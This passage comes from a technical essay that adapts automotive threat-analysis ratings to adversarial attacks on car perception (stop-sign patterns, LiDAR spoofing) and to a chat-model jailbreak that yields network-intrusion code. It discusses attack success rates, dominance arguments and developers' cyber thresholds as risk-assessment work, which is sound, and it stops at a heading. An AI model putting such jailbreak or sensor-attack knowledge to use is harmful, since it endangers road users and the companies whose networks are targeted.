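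Breier and Hou's rule for choosing among profiles is to take, for each damage scenario, the attacker with the widest access among those who could cause it. For the speed limiter, that is the owner. For a chat model's refusal of cyberattack requests, it is the holder of open weights if the developer has published the weights. If the model is available only through accounts, the attacker is a vetted customer for functions that vetting unlocks and an ordinary customer for everything else. The analyst should record which profiles they left out and why, since a company can start vetting customers or publish a model long after the analyst has rated the attack.

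In the stop sign attack, the attacker is a stranger with a printer, a public recognition model and some knowledge of machine learning. The stranger can visit the junction but never touches a car. They want cars to drive through without stopping, stand to gain little money and risk prosecution. In the jailbreak, the attacker is a customer with an ordinary account, no vetted status and reasonable programming skills. The customer wants working code to break into one company's network and hopes to profit from what they find there. They expect to lose the account at worst, unless somebody traces the break-in.

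## Step two: rate the harm and who suffers it

After identifying who might attack, the analyst rates how badly a successful attack would harm road users in each of the standard's four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy.

Ansys' *Risk Graph*, a help page for the company's risk analysis software, gives the safety wording that the HEAVENS method adopted from ISO 26262. HEAVENS has its own names for the levels, but the table uses the ISO 26262 names.

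| Level | Safety harm |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No injury |
| Moderate | Light and moderate injuries |
| Major | Severe and life-threatening injuries (survival probable) |
| Severe | Life-threatening injuries (survival uncertain), fatal injuries |

*Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) uses a headlight as an example. If the light fails unexpectedly, the safety harm is major. If the driver can't switch it on, the safety harm is only moderate, because that is less dangerous than losing the light while driving at night. The operational harm is major in both cases, since the car has to go to a mechanic, and the financial and privacy harms are negligible.

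The risk matrix has room for only one impact level, so the company has to combine the four ratings. According to itemis, which sells software for this kind of analysis, companies can choose how to do this and usually take the highest rating. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, instead attribute a weighted sum to the standard:

I = 10 × (S + F) + O + P

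The letters stand for the safety, financial, operational and privacy ratings, where negligible counts as 0, moderate as 1, major as 10 and severe as 100. The sudden headlight failure scores 110 and the light that won't switch on scores 20, although both are "major" if the company uses only the highest of the four ratings. The formula probably comes from HEAVENS, whose safety values of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 are the same numbers multiplied by ten. The formula gives privacy little weight, so a severe privacy breach scores 100, the same as a major injury. Benyahya and colleagues object to this and let the analyst set each weight between 0 and 10.

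### One death or a hundred

A single death is enough for the top safety impact rating, severe. An attack that killed people in a thousand cars would also be rated severe and, at the same feasibility, would get the same risk value.

In *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats*, Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues criticise the standard for being limited to the individual vehicle. They simulate traffic during an attack and count the outcomes in each ISO 26262 severity class, from S3 (the top level in the table above) down to S0 (no injury). In one scenario, an attacker makes a car brake suddenly and other cars run into it, resulting in two S3 outcomes, four S2, one S1 and no S0. An analyst can use these counts to compare one pile-up with another, which the word "severe" does not allow.

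Jayaratne and colleagues rate operational harm by comparing traffic speed and flow with a normal day. If the average speed falls from 100 to 70 km/h, the ratio is 0.70 and the impact is moderate. If the ratio is below 0.25, the impact is severe. They offer these thresholds as a template that others can adjust.

The older EVITA project had already tried to count vehicles. Henniger, Apvrille and colleagues, in *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks*, describe its five severity classes, which in condensed form are:

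| Class | Safety | Financial | Operational | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | No loss | No effect | No unauthorised access to data |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | About €10 | Driver notices nothing | Anonymous data |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | About €100 | Driver notices worse performance | Driver or vehicle identified |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | About €1,000 | Significant effect | Driver or vehicle tracked |
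| 4 | Class 3 harm in multiple vehicles | Class 3 losses for multiple vehicles | Class 3 effect on multiple vehicles | Tracking of multiple vehicles |

The same rule applies further down the table, where harm to multiple vehicles moves an attack up one class. Severe injuries are class 2 in one car, for example, and class 3 in several. EVITA also listed harm to groups as a separate threat, with a city's or a state's economy as the target.

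This is only slightly better than stopping at one death, because "multiple" begins at two. A crash that kills one person in each of two cars is in the same class as an attack on a whole fleet.

### Crediting a driver who can still brake

ISO 26262 also rates controllability, which is how well the driver can still avoid an accident after something has gone wrong. EVITA borrowed the idea and defined four classes. In class 1, a normal human response normally prevents the accident. In class 2, avoiding it is difficult but usually possible with a sensible response. In class 3, it is very difficult, and an experienced driver keeps some control only in favourable circumstances. In class 4, no human response can affect the outcome.

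Controllability affects only the safety risk. Henniger and colleagues rate an attack that makes a car brake without reason at severity 2 for safety and 3 for operation, with controllability 2. If the attacker does this by faking a warning from nearby cars, the attack has the second-highest of five probability levels, and the safety and operational risks are both 4. The safety risk matches the operational risk despite its lower severity because the situation is harder to control. Other risks stop at 6, but a safety risk can reach "7+", a level Henniger and colleagues consider unlikely to be acceptable to anyone.

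The credit assumes there is a driver. Benyahya and colleagues point out that an earlier method, TARA+, includes the driver's control in the impact rating, so it doesn't work for fully automated cars. Their method moves the human factor to the feasibility rating and includes remote operators as well as people in the car. Either rating can work, as long as the analyst credits the driver only once.

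For the stop sign, the credit can be large if an attentive driver is at the wheel and can brake, but a self-driving car may have nobody to do so.

The user of a jailbroken model earns no such credit. Only the target company's security staff could still prevent the damage, and they may not notice the intruder for weeks. An analyst could reasonably give some credit for a target with round-the-clock monitoring, but none for a small firm without security staff. The developer usually can't know which kind of target the user will choose, so it's safer to give no credit.

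### The same scale for a junction and a chat model

The harm from the stop sign attack is fairly easy to rate. The pattern on the sign can affect one car after another until someone removes it, and the victims are the people in those cars and others at the junction.

For the jailbreak, the analyst first has to replace "road user" with "anyone harmed by what the customer does with the answer". The four categories still make sense after that change, but the amounts of money are too low. €1,000 is a heavy loss on EVITA's scale, and almost any break-in to a company's network would cost more than that. A developer therefore has to set its own amounts and write them down.

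A more serious difficulty is that a single jailbreak can lead to very different harms. The table gives plausible ratings for the stop sign and for three ways a customer might use the same attack code.

| Damage scenario | Safety | Financial | Operational | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car drives through the junction and hits another | Severe | Moderate | Major | Negligible |
| Customer copies one company's records and sells them | Negligible | Major | Moderate | Major |
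| Customer shuts down a hospital's computers | Severe | Major | Severe | Moderate |
| Customer tests a network with its owner's permission | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The three jailbreak rows differ only in what the customer does next, but the harm depends just as much on the model's ability. If the model writes code that doesn't run, its answer leads to none of these harms, even though the safeguards failed completely.

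The damage scenarios should reflect what the model can do and what the attackers in the profile want. If an analyst rated every jailbreak by the hospital case, every jailbreak would be severe and the impact rating would not help anyone decide what to fix first. Developers often test a model before adding safeguards to find out the most it can do. If the model fails to get into well-defended networks in those tests, no damage scenario should assume that it succeeds. The customer in the running example wants to profit from one company's data, so the second row applies and the impact is major.

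### How AI developers set severity levels

AI developers mostly classify what models can do rather than the harm from particular attacks. Their published safety frameworks set thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs further tests or stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, compares the cybersecurity thresholds of six of its members as of January 2026. Several of these thresholds refer to zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that defenders don't yet know about) or to uplift (how much more harm someone can do with a model than with other available tools).

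| Developer | Cybersecurity threshold, in short |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation, beyond what public research and tools allow |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
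| Meta | Three outcomes: automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network; automated exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can patch them; widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud |
| Microsoft | Four levels from low to critical, based on the attacker's skill and what the model helps them do |
| OpenAI | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Critical: can, for example, find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help |

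These thresholds often concern models that significantly help people with little expertise or models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. Meta's thresholds are the closest to damage scenarios because they describe outcomes. However, none of the thresholds in the Forum's comparison gives a number of victims or an amount of money.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges several gaps. Developers describe uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" and must judge for themselves what that means. They don't agree on what counts as state-of-the-art security, although some thresholds depend on it. Most focus on unskilled attackers and don't cover what highly skilled groups could do with the same model. It is also unclear whether a threshold refers to one attacker who causes a disaster or many novices who each cause a little harm. The car ratings are similarly unclear about whether they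 refer to one crash or many.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice leaves developers just as much freedom. It names four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer that signs the code must define risk tiers for each, including at least one its models have not yet reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) notes that the code doesn't prescribe where the tiers begin. METR evaluates AI models, and its draft shows what a developer's framework under the code might look like.

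METR's example tier for cyber offence is unusually specific, so a second evaluator could check whether a model has reached it. A model reaches the tier if it can carry out damaging attacks by itself at no more than the cost of human experts. In practice, this means succeeding half the time on attack exercises that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer would then have to secure the model against theft by most attackers and check the identity of customers who want its advanced attack capabilities. But the tier still measures ability, and METR warns that the example safeguards may be insufficient.

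So neither the frameworks nor the code gives an analyst a ready-made impact rating for a jailbreak. Their tiers help set an upper limit on that rating, because a jailbreak can't release an ability that the model lacks. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale grades jailbreaks rather than models. Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm" needs extra care, because it normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. An analyst who used it as an impact level and then combined it with feasibility would count the probability twice.

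### When there is an easier way

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. None of these methods requires a computed pattern or any knowledge of machine learning, and knocking the sign down works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs even if nobody attacks it.

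Gilmer and colleagues were criticising research that defended image recognition against tiny changes without asking why an attacker would make only tiny changes. They question whether a particular attack gives the attacker anything that a simpler one doesn't, and they accept that a less noticeable attack may last longer or be easier to deny. Their argument doesn't show that attacks on perception are harmless.

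Breier and Hou turn this into a formal condition. Let v(P) be the levels of the five attack-potential factors that an attack path P needs: time, expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment. Let C(P) be the set of damage scenarios that P can cause. Another path P′ dominates P if

C(P′) ⊇ C(P) and v(P′) ≤ v(P) in every component.

Path P′ dominates path P if it causes at least the same harms and needs no more of any factor. The analyst compares only the levels, so they can check this before adding up scores. If P′ dominates P, its feasibility rating can't be lower than P's, and P adds nothing to the risk as long as P′ remains possible.

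The next step depends on whether the carmaker can remove the easier path. While the gateway's debug port is open, for example, there is no point in testing whether an expert could extract its secret key by measuring the chip's power use. Once the carmaker locks the port, the expert's method may be the easiest one left. Breier and Hou call dominance remediable if a control in the system under analysis can end it, and inherent if none can. Their example of inherent dominance is a laboratory attack that only makes a control unit restart. The same attacker could silence the unit by flooding the shared wiring with messages, which the network's design always allows.

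If the damage scenario is a car that fails to stop, knocking down the stop sign probably dominates the printed pattern, because it takes less time and skill and requires no special equipment or greater access to the junction. The result changes if the damage scenario is a sign that fools one make of car for weeks while human drivers see nothing wrong, because somebody would soon report a sign on the ground. Car software that recognises a junction and slows down without seeing a sign protects against both attacks.

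### A textbook, a search engine or a weaker model

People often defend an AI model's answer by pointing out that the information is already public. Under the dominance test, this defence works if getting the information elsewhere needs no more of any factor than the jailbreak does and can lead to the same harms. For example, a jailbreak that gets the model to explain how a well-known type of software flaw arises adds nothing, because anyone can find the same explanation with a search engine in a minute, without an account that the developer could close.

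Working attack code for a particular network is harder to dismiss. Suppose a proficient customer with a jailbreak gets it within a day, but would need a month and expert skills to write it from a textbook. The knowledge is public in both cases, and the textbook is better on access because nobody can ban its reader. But the reader still has to apply that knowledge to the network, which takes more time and expertise, and the condition fails if even one factor is worse.

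The standard's feasibility rating may still not show this difference. With public knowledge, unlimited access and ordinary equipment, the textbook route scores 4 for time and 6 for expertise, and the total of 10 rates as high feasibility. Even if account bans add nothing to its score, the jailbreak scores 0 for time and 3 for expertise, and that total of 3 also rates as high. A threat scenario usually takes the rating of its easiest path, so adding the jailbreak leaves the rating unchanged, although it cuts a month of expert work to a day. The analyst should therefore record both scores as well as the shared rating.

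A weaker model passes the test only if its output is good enough to cause the same harms. Its code may work against an unpatched test machine but not against the customer's target company. In that case C(P′) is too small, however easy the model is to use. The best evidence comes from an uplift study, in which some participants use the AI model, others use a search engine or other existing tools, and researchers compare their results.

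The argument has another weakness when the alternative is a competitor's model. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models with equally easy jailbreaks. Each path then meets the condition for dominating the other. Neither company controls its competitor's safeguards, so both could call the dominance inherent and leave their own jailbreak unfixed. Both would be following the rule, and the customer would still get the attack code. Unlike a textbook, which can't be recalled, a competitor's model could be fixed next week. Breier and Hou require the analyst to record the assumption behind any path they exclude. For a jailbreak, that record should name the alternative and the date someone last checked that it still worked.

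### Counting scale twice

Analysts most often get the impact of a jailbreak wrong by counting its scale twice. They rate feasibility higher because anyone can copy the jailbreak, then rate impact higher because thousands of people could use it. Breier and Hou warn against the same mistake for cars, where it can happen with shared keys like the one in the gateway.

In one attack on such a key, for example, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip's power supply so that the chip skips an access check. They score repeating a known attack of this kind at 1 for time, 3 for expertise, 0 for knowledge and 4 for equipment, a total of 8 before adding the score for window of opportunity. They rate the impact as major.

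| How the analyst treats scale | Window score | Sum and feasibility | Impact | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each car has its own key, so the attacker needs a stranger's car | 10 | 18, medium | Major | 3 |
| All cars share a key, so any spare unit will do | 0 | 8, high | Major | 4 |
| Shared key, and the analyst also raises the impact "because it affects the whole fleet" | 0 | 8, high | Severe | 5 |

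The correct value for the shared key is 4, not 5. Giving it a 5 treats a leaked diagnostic key as equal to an attack that lets someone run their own software on the gateway, which Breier and Hou rate as severe.

With jailbreaks, the error can also create unnecessary work. Suppose a widely shared jailbreak only makes a model write rude limericks. Its impact is negligible and its feasibility is high, so the risk value is 1. An analyst who raises the impact to moderate because millions of people could use it gets a 3, the level at which companies commonly start to act.

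However, many small harms can add up to a large one. If ten thousand people each use a jailbreak to cheat one victim out of €100, the victims lose €1 million in total. The analyst needs to ask whether the scale comes from one act or from many people repeating it. If one customer breaks into a software supplier and reaches a thousand of its clients, the impact rating should reflect all thousand victims of that single act. If a thousand customers each break into one company, the impact is one company's loss. Easy copying raises the feasibility, and quantitative models of uplift are used to estimate the number of customers separately. An analyst who uses EVITA's classes has to be especially careful, because an attack already moves up a class when it harms more than one vehicle.

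## Step three: rate a perception attack on a vehicle

If a car misses the stop sign, drives through the junction and hits another car, the impact is severe. In the standard's example matrix, the risk value then ranges from 2 to 5, depending on how feasible the attack is. The three rating approaches give different feasibility ratings, and two of them first require deciding how close the attacker gets to the car.

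### Touching the sign but not the car

The attack vector levels describe attacks on computers, and none fits well when someone sticks a pattern on a sign and leaves before any car arrives.

The attacker never touches the camera or anything else on the car, which weakens the case for "physical", the obvious choice given that the attacker has to visit the junction and handle something there. "Local" is defensible because the car itself processes the harmful input. CVSS analysts treat a malicious document the same way, since the attacker prepares it elsewhere and the damage happens when a program on the victim's computer opens it. "Adjacent" also has a case, because the pattern reaches the camera through the air over a limited distance, much as a Bluetooth attack reaches a car's radio. Only "network" can be ruled out, because the attacker can't put up the sticker remotely.

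If the impact is severe, rating the attack "physical" gives a risk value of 2, "local" gives 3 and "adjacent" gives 4. A carmaker that starts to reduce risks at 3 would therefore ignore the attack if it is rated "physical" but act on it if it is rated "local" or "adjacent".

The CVSS approach also rates what privileges the attacker needs, whether they need help from anyone else, and how complex the attack is. Assuming the attacker needs no privileges or help, only complexity is left to rate. It is high if success depends on things the attacker can't control, such as the car's software or the light that day, and low if the attacker already has a pattern that works.

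| Attack vector | Rating by vector alone | CVSS, high complexity | CVSS, low complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Very low | 0.52, very low | 0.91, very low |
| Local | Low | 1.44, low | 2.52, medium |
| Adjacent | Medium | 1.62, low | 2.84, medium |

Even the assumption that the attack needs no user interaction is debatable, since the attack does nothing until somebody drives past. If the analyst counts driving past as user interaction, the score falls from 2.52 to 1.83 and the rating drops from medium to low.

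"Adjacent" is probably the best of the three, because the attack works at a distance and the attacker needs no access to the vehicle. The analyst should record that this rating is a choice. Breier and Hou give worked examples that are a good guide to other physical attacks, but they exclude this case, saying that sensor spoofing and electromagnetic interference "need their own feasibility interpretation".

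Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) rated a very similar attack in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, which applies TARA to the perception software of highly automated cars. In their scenario, a sticker on a vehicle makes the software perceive an empty road. They rate the impact as high because of a potential crash, the feasibility as medium because the attacker "needs physical proximity", and the risk as high. They also give medium feasibility to placing a crafted object in the scene, because it takes physical access. Under the vector approach, physical access would make the feasibility very low. Both of their reasons concern where the attacker has to be, not how often such an attack works on a real car.

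### Adding up the effort

The attack-potential approach doesn't need a vector. The table scores the attack for someone who develops a pattern from scratch and for someone who prints a pattern that already works on the target car. The choices are illustrative.

| Factor | Developing a pattern | Reusing a working pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 month: 4 | Up to 1 day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
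| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Sum and feasibility | 14, medium | 4, high |
| Risk value if the impact is severe | 4 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues' experience supports most of the first column. None of the three methods they tested had public code, so they rebuilt all three from the papers and consulted the original researchers, which takes an expert. They computed the patterns against public models. The window is moderate because anyone can walk up to a road sign, but working on it for ten minutes attracts attention, and a road crew may remove the result. The equipment is a printer. The team also borrowed or rented the cars, and an analyst who counts a test car as specialised equipment would get 18, which is still medium.

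A sum of 14 is the lowest that rates as medium. If the attacker needs a week instead of a month, is proficient instead of expert, or has an easy window instead of a moderate one, the sum is 11 and feasibility is high. If the work takes up to six months, the sum is 27 and feasibility is very low. A second analyst could reasonably make any of these changes, so the individual scores are more informative than the rating.

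The five factors don't include the chance that the pattern works. The sum of 14 is the rating for a month of expert work that ends with a sticker on a sign, whether or not any car then fails to detect the sign.

### Results from production cars

Wang and colleagues measured a 6.67% success rate on production cars. All the successes came from two methods that hid the stop sign from the same car, and neither method could hide a 25 mph speed limit sign from it.

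The papers that introduced the methods were a poor guide to which one would work. All three had measured transfer, or how often a pattern computed against one recognition model also fools a different one. The method with the best reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car that they didn't identify. The method with the worst rate, 18.9%, produced one of the two working patterns. An analyst who applies a paper's success rate to another car could therefore overestimate or underestimate the attack.

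The camera itself may explain part of this. In *SoK*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) reviewed 77 papers on the security and robustness of vehicle cameras and classified the attacks using ISO/SAE 21434. They point out that most attack research neglects what happens between the lens and the recognition software. The image sensor often uses a different colour filter from an ordinary camera's, and later stages reduce noise, adjust tones, and scale or crop the picture. An attacker who optimises a pattern on ordinary photographs doesn't know which of its details will survive this processing. Kühr and colleagues also complain that papers make such different assumptions about the attacker that the feasibility of their attacks is hard to compare.

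Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is generous because it counts all of each brand's sales based on one model. Their results are more useful for showing how much cars differ than for describing the average car.

### Hiding a sign and faking one

The memory for detected signs, which three of the four cars have, makes it harder to hide a sign but easier to fake one. Suppose the car has n separate moments on its approach at which it could detect and store the sign, and the attack succeeds at each moment with probability p, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time. To make a fake sign appear, it has to succeed only once, because the car then remembers the fake. The probabilities are

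hiding = pⁿ

faking = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.9 and n is 10, an attacker has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of hiding the sign. With the same figures, a fake sign is practically certain to appear. Even a fake with only a 10% chance of working at each moment has about a 65% chance of appearing.

The number of moments is roughly

n = d / (v × t)

where d is the distance over which the car can see the sign, v is its speed and t is the shortest time it needs to store a sign. Wang and colleagues found that one second is enough, but couldn't tell how much less would do. A car that sees a sign from 30 metres away and approaches at 30 mph has about two such moments if t is one second, and about 45 if t is a twentieth of a second.

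The team then measured how well each method hides a printed stop sign at different distances. This time, they tested against the same model that the attacker had used to compute the pattern. They used a version of the hiding formula that lets p change with distance, and averaged the results over several speeds and storage times.

| Method | Average share of camera frames in which the sign is hidden | Estimated chance of hiding it for the whole approach |
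|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in every frame between 25 and 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A high average doesn't help the attacker if the car detects the sign once at close range. A fake sign can succeed with a low average because it only has to be detected once. SIB's fake signs fooled the model in only about a third as many frames as its hiding patterns, but the estimated chance that a fake appears at some point is 87.6%.

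These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that each moment of the approach is independent, which is doubtful. The light, the print and the recognition software stay the same throughout an approach, so a pattern that works at one moment is more likely to work at the next. If the moments were perfectly linked, the chance of hiding the sign would be p. The road tests suggest the moments are linked, because each combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three. The formula therefore probably underestimates the chance of hiding the sign.

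Speed also matters. The team drove the production cars at 5 mph, which gave each car six times as many chances to detect a sign as it would have had at 30 mph. On this account, the slow tests favoured the car, and a hiding pattern that failed on the rooftop might do better on a road. Motion blur and vibration could cancel that advantage. Nobody has published the comparison for these cars. The memory also can't fully explain why the attacks failed, because the one car without it recognised every altered stop sign.

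Hiding an object and faking one belong in separate attack paths with separate damage scenarios. A hidden stop sign can send a car through a junction, while a fake one can make it brake where the driver behind doesn't expect it. An analyst who gives both attacks the same feasibility rating because both use a printed pattern will probably rate the fake too low.

### From a fooled model to a wrong manoeuvre

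In a self-driving car, other software processes the recognition model's output before the car brakes, and it may correct a recognition error or pass it on. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of autonomous vehicles, point out that a successful attack on one component doesn't guarantee harm by the whole vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a case in which an attack made the detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system.

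The most careful test of this kind shows that the outcome depends on what the attacker wants the car to do. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs from a public driving-simulator competition. They left the programs unchanged and assumed that the attacker knew all the parameters of the vision model but had no access to the rest of the software.

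Patches designed to make the car stop worked on all three programs. Neither a patch of random noise nor one computed without allowing for the simulator's lighting stopped the car in the one program the team tested them on. Patches designed to steer the car out of its lane failed at first, even though they fooled the vision model. In two of the programs, the model predicts a path, which a separate controller turns into steering commands. If the path points too far from the next GPS waypoint on the route, a fixed rule overrides the model and steers the car towards the waypoint. When the team switched off that rule in one program, the car left its lane. In the other, the attack still failed, probably because of the controller. In the program where the car left its lane, the rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town.

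This is good evidence that a simple rule can defeat an attack that fools the model completely, but weaker evidence about stopping real cars. The team turned off realistic lighting on the patches, the attacker knew more than a stranger at a junction would, and none of the three programs is known to run in a commercial car.

In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), the attacker wanted a simulated car to stop for a stop sign that wasn't there. A pedestrian carried a picture of a camellia with an adversarial pattern hidden in it. When the picture was present, the driving program reported more stop signs than pedestrians, but the car never came to a full stop in ten runs, whether the pedestrian stood still or walked. The attack had some success in fooling the detector but none in stopping the car.

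Newer driving software often has fewer separate stages, and a single network may choose a path directly from camera images. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested one patch design on four such planners, using recorded drives. On a single recording, the patch had a 100% success rate on all four by the study's own measure. The collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planners and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third. A patch of random texture also scored 100% on one planner without changing its collision rate, so the success measure can't be trusted on its own. Across all the recordings, the effect varied by planner. One planner's score fell by at most 3.3%, while another came within a dangerously short time of a collision in 22.8% of cases, up from 4.9%.

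An analyst who reads "100% success" should therefore ask what succeeded. Only a change in the car's movement counts towards the damage scenario.

A defence that blocks one path may also leave another open. Zhang and colleagues trace how a false object could make a car brake hard. On the direct path, the attacker must fake an object within about 5 metres, which is difficult against modern sensors. But the attacker could instead fake a moving vehicle further away and keep it in view for several frames. The car's prediction software may then calculate that the fake vehicle is about to cut in, causing the planner to brake. An analyst who considered only the direct path would rate the threat scenario too low.

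### LiDAR spoofing at speed

Many self-driving cars also use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A printed pattern has little effect on it, but an attacker can shine a laser at the sensor to erase real objects from its readings or add false ones. Until recently, demonstrations of this attack were limited to distances of 15 metres and, when the target was approaching, speeds of 5 km/h.

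Sato, Suzuki and colleagues removed most of those limits in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025. They built a roadside device that finds the sensor with an infrared camera, follows it with a precise motor and fires an array of lasers at it. On a private test road, the device aimed at a car from 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, it kept a pedestrian hidden from the car's object detector at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, its braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

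Some newer sensors check whether a returning pulse is their own. A modified attack on one of these hid the pedestrian every time when the car was more than 40 metres away, but only about half the time at 20 to 30 metres. Even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian in only 49% of the measurements at that closer range, so the laser may have contributed almost nothing there.

The team also attacked a small vehicle that was driving itself with Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, the vehicle hit the inflatable car. When the team projected a false wall instead, the vehicle stopped and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. But the crash happened at 5 km/h and the false wall test at 15 km/h. In the 60 km/h test, a person drove, the pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane,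 and the team measured only the detector's output. For safety reasons, nobody has yet tested an attack on a self-driving car at high speed. Together, the low-speed crash and the high-speed detector results make a serious crash plausible.

Other LiDAR attacks need different access. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes electromagnetic interference that hid objects from a moving car's sensor in more than 80% of attempts. The attacker had to stay within 4 metres, and the car drove at less than 10 km/h. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) targets the software that works out the car's position by matching laser measurements to a map. In tests on real ground vehicles, the attack made three popular positioning methods wrong by more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane.

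The roadside laser gets a lower feasibility rating than the sticker. Someone who builds it from scratch might need up to six months (17), several experts (8), public knowledge (0), a moderate window (4) and bespoke equipment (7). The sum is 36, far into the very low band. If the work took only a month, the sum would be 23 and the feasibility low. The laser worked nearly every time at the distances that matter, at least against the older type of sensor, while the stickers rate medium despite failing in 28 of 30 combinations. The sticker rates higher because the attack-potential scores add up what an attacker needs to mount the attack and leave out how often it works.

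### What people have done to cars on real roads

Interference with automated vehicles on public roads has been much cruder. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis run by Cruise and Waymo. The cars stopped and did not move until somebody removed the cone. The protests came shortly before a state regulator decided whether the two companies could expand their paid services. Crowds also set robotaxis on fire in San Francisco in February 2024 and in Los Angeles in June 2025.

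The cone is a useful check on the three approaches because it certainly works and is the best-known case of deliberate interference with robotaxis. The protester touches the car, so the vector is physical, and both the vector approach and CVSS rate the attack's feasibility very low. The attack potential approach rates it high, with a sum of at most 4, because placing the cone takes no time, skill, secret knowledge or special equipment, and a robotaxi at a red light offers at least a moderate window of opportunity. If a stranded car counts as a moderate impact, the risk value is 1, the lowest possible, under the vector approach and CVSS, and 3 under attack potential.

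Nobody appears to have publicly documented a malicious use of a computed adversarial pattern against a car on a public road. The known cases are researchers' demonstrations. This is consistent with attackers preferring the easiest method, as Gilmer and colleagues argued with their example of a bag over a stop sign. The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a car that misses a sign leaves few traces and an investigator could mistake the pattern for graffiti. Sato and colleagues suggest that an attack on the sensors could damage public trust in the technology, a motive that a cone or a thrown rock serves less well.

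### Making room for failure

The attack-potential approach assumes that an attacker who puts in the effort gets the result. That is reasonable for an open debug port, where the attacker connects a probe and reads the memory. With a printed pattern, however, the chance of failure is usually the most important fact about the attack, and the analyst has to account for it somewhere in the rating.

Failed patterns count toward elapsed time because trying them is part of developing the attack. Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each, so an attacker with a rented car can try several patterns in an afternoon. Two of the six stop sign patterns fooled one car. An attacker who targets that model would soon find one of them, and a month is a fair estimate for the whole project. All six failed on the other car that reads stop signs, so the attacker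 would need a new method, which might take up to six months. That would raise the sum from 14 to 27, lowering feasibility from medium to very low and the risk value from 4 to 2.

Adding extra time to the rating makes sense for an attacker who is targeting one model and can test on it. An attacker who doesn't care which cars miss the sign will put up one pattern and leave it there. In that case, it makes more sense to keep the score of 14 and record the success rate beside it. Suppose 2,000 cars pass a junction each day, a tenth of them rely on sign recognition, and the pattern works on a quarter of those. Then 50 cars a day miss the sign, although most of their drivers will see it and brake. The analyst should use either the extra time or the success rate for any one attack path, but not both, because they account for the same failures.

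The overall figure of 6.67% is a bad choice for either purpose. It averages results from four cars but doesn't describe any of them, because two patterns always worked on one car and no pattern worked on the other three. A carmaker can test the car it builds instead of relying on the average.

In rating hardware attacks, Breier and Hou give no credit for resistance that depends on the particular implementation until there is evidence for it. In the most serious cases, they accept only test results from production-representative units, not a description of the countermeasure. This standard carries over well to vehicles. A carmaker can't rate the sticker attack's feasibility as very low because other companies' cars resisted it, or because its own car keeps signs in memory. It would have to try several patterns on its own car, at normal speeds and in different light. Without such tests, the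 stop sign attack keeps its sum of 14 and its medium feasibility. The maker of the car that lost its stop sign already has test results showing that the attack works. For anyone who has one of the two working patterns, the sum is 4, feasibility is high and the risk value is 5 until the maker changes the software.

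## Step four: rate a jailbreak with the same tables

A jailbreak is easy to place on the attack vector scale, unlike the sticker on the stop sign. The customer types it into a service on the internet, so the vector is network and feasibility is high. In the standard's example matrix, high feasibility gives a risk value of 5 for a severe impact and 4 for a major impact, which is the impact rating in the running example.

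A model with no safeguards would get the same rating as one whose safeguards had withstood years of attacks. This is the reverse of the open debug port, which rates very low by vector because the attack is physical. In both cases, the rating depends only on the vector, regardless of the defences.

### What CVSS adds

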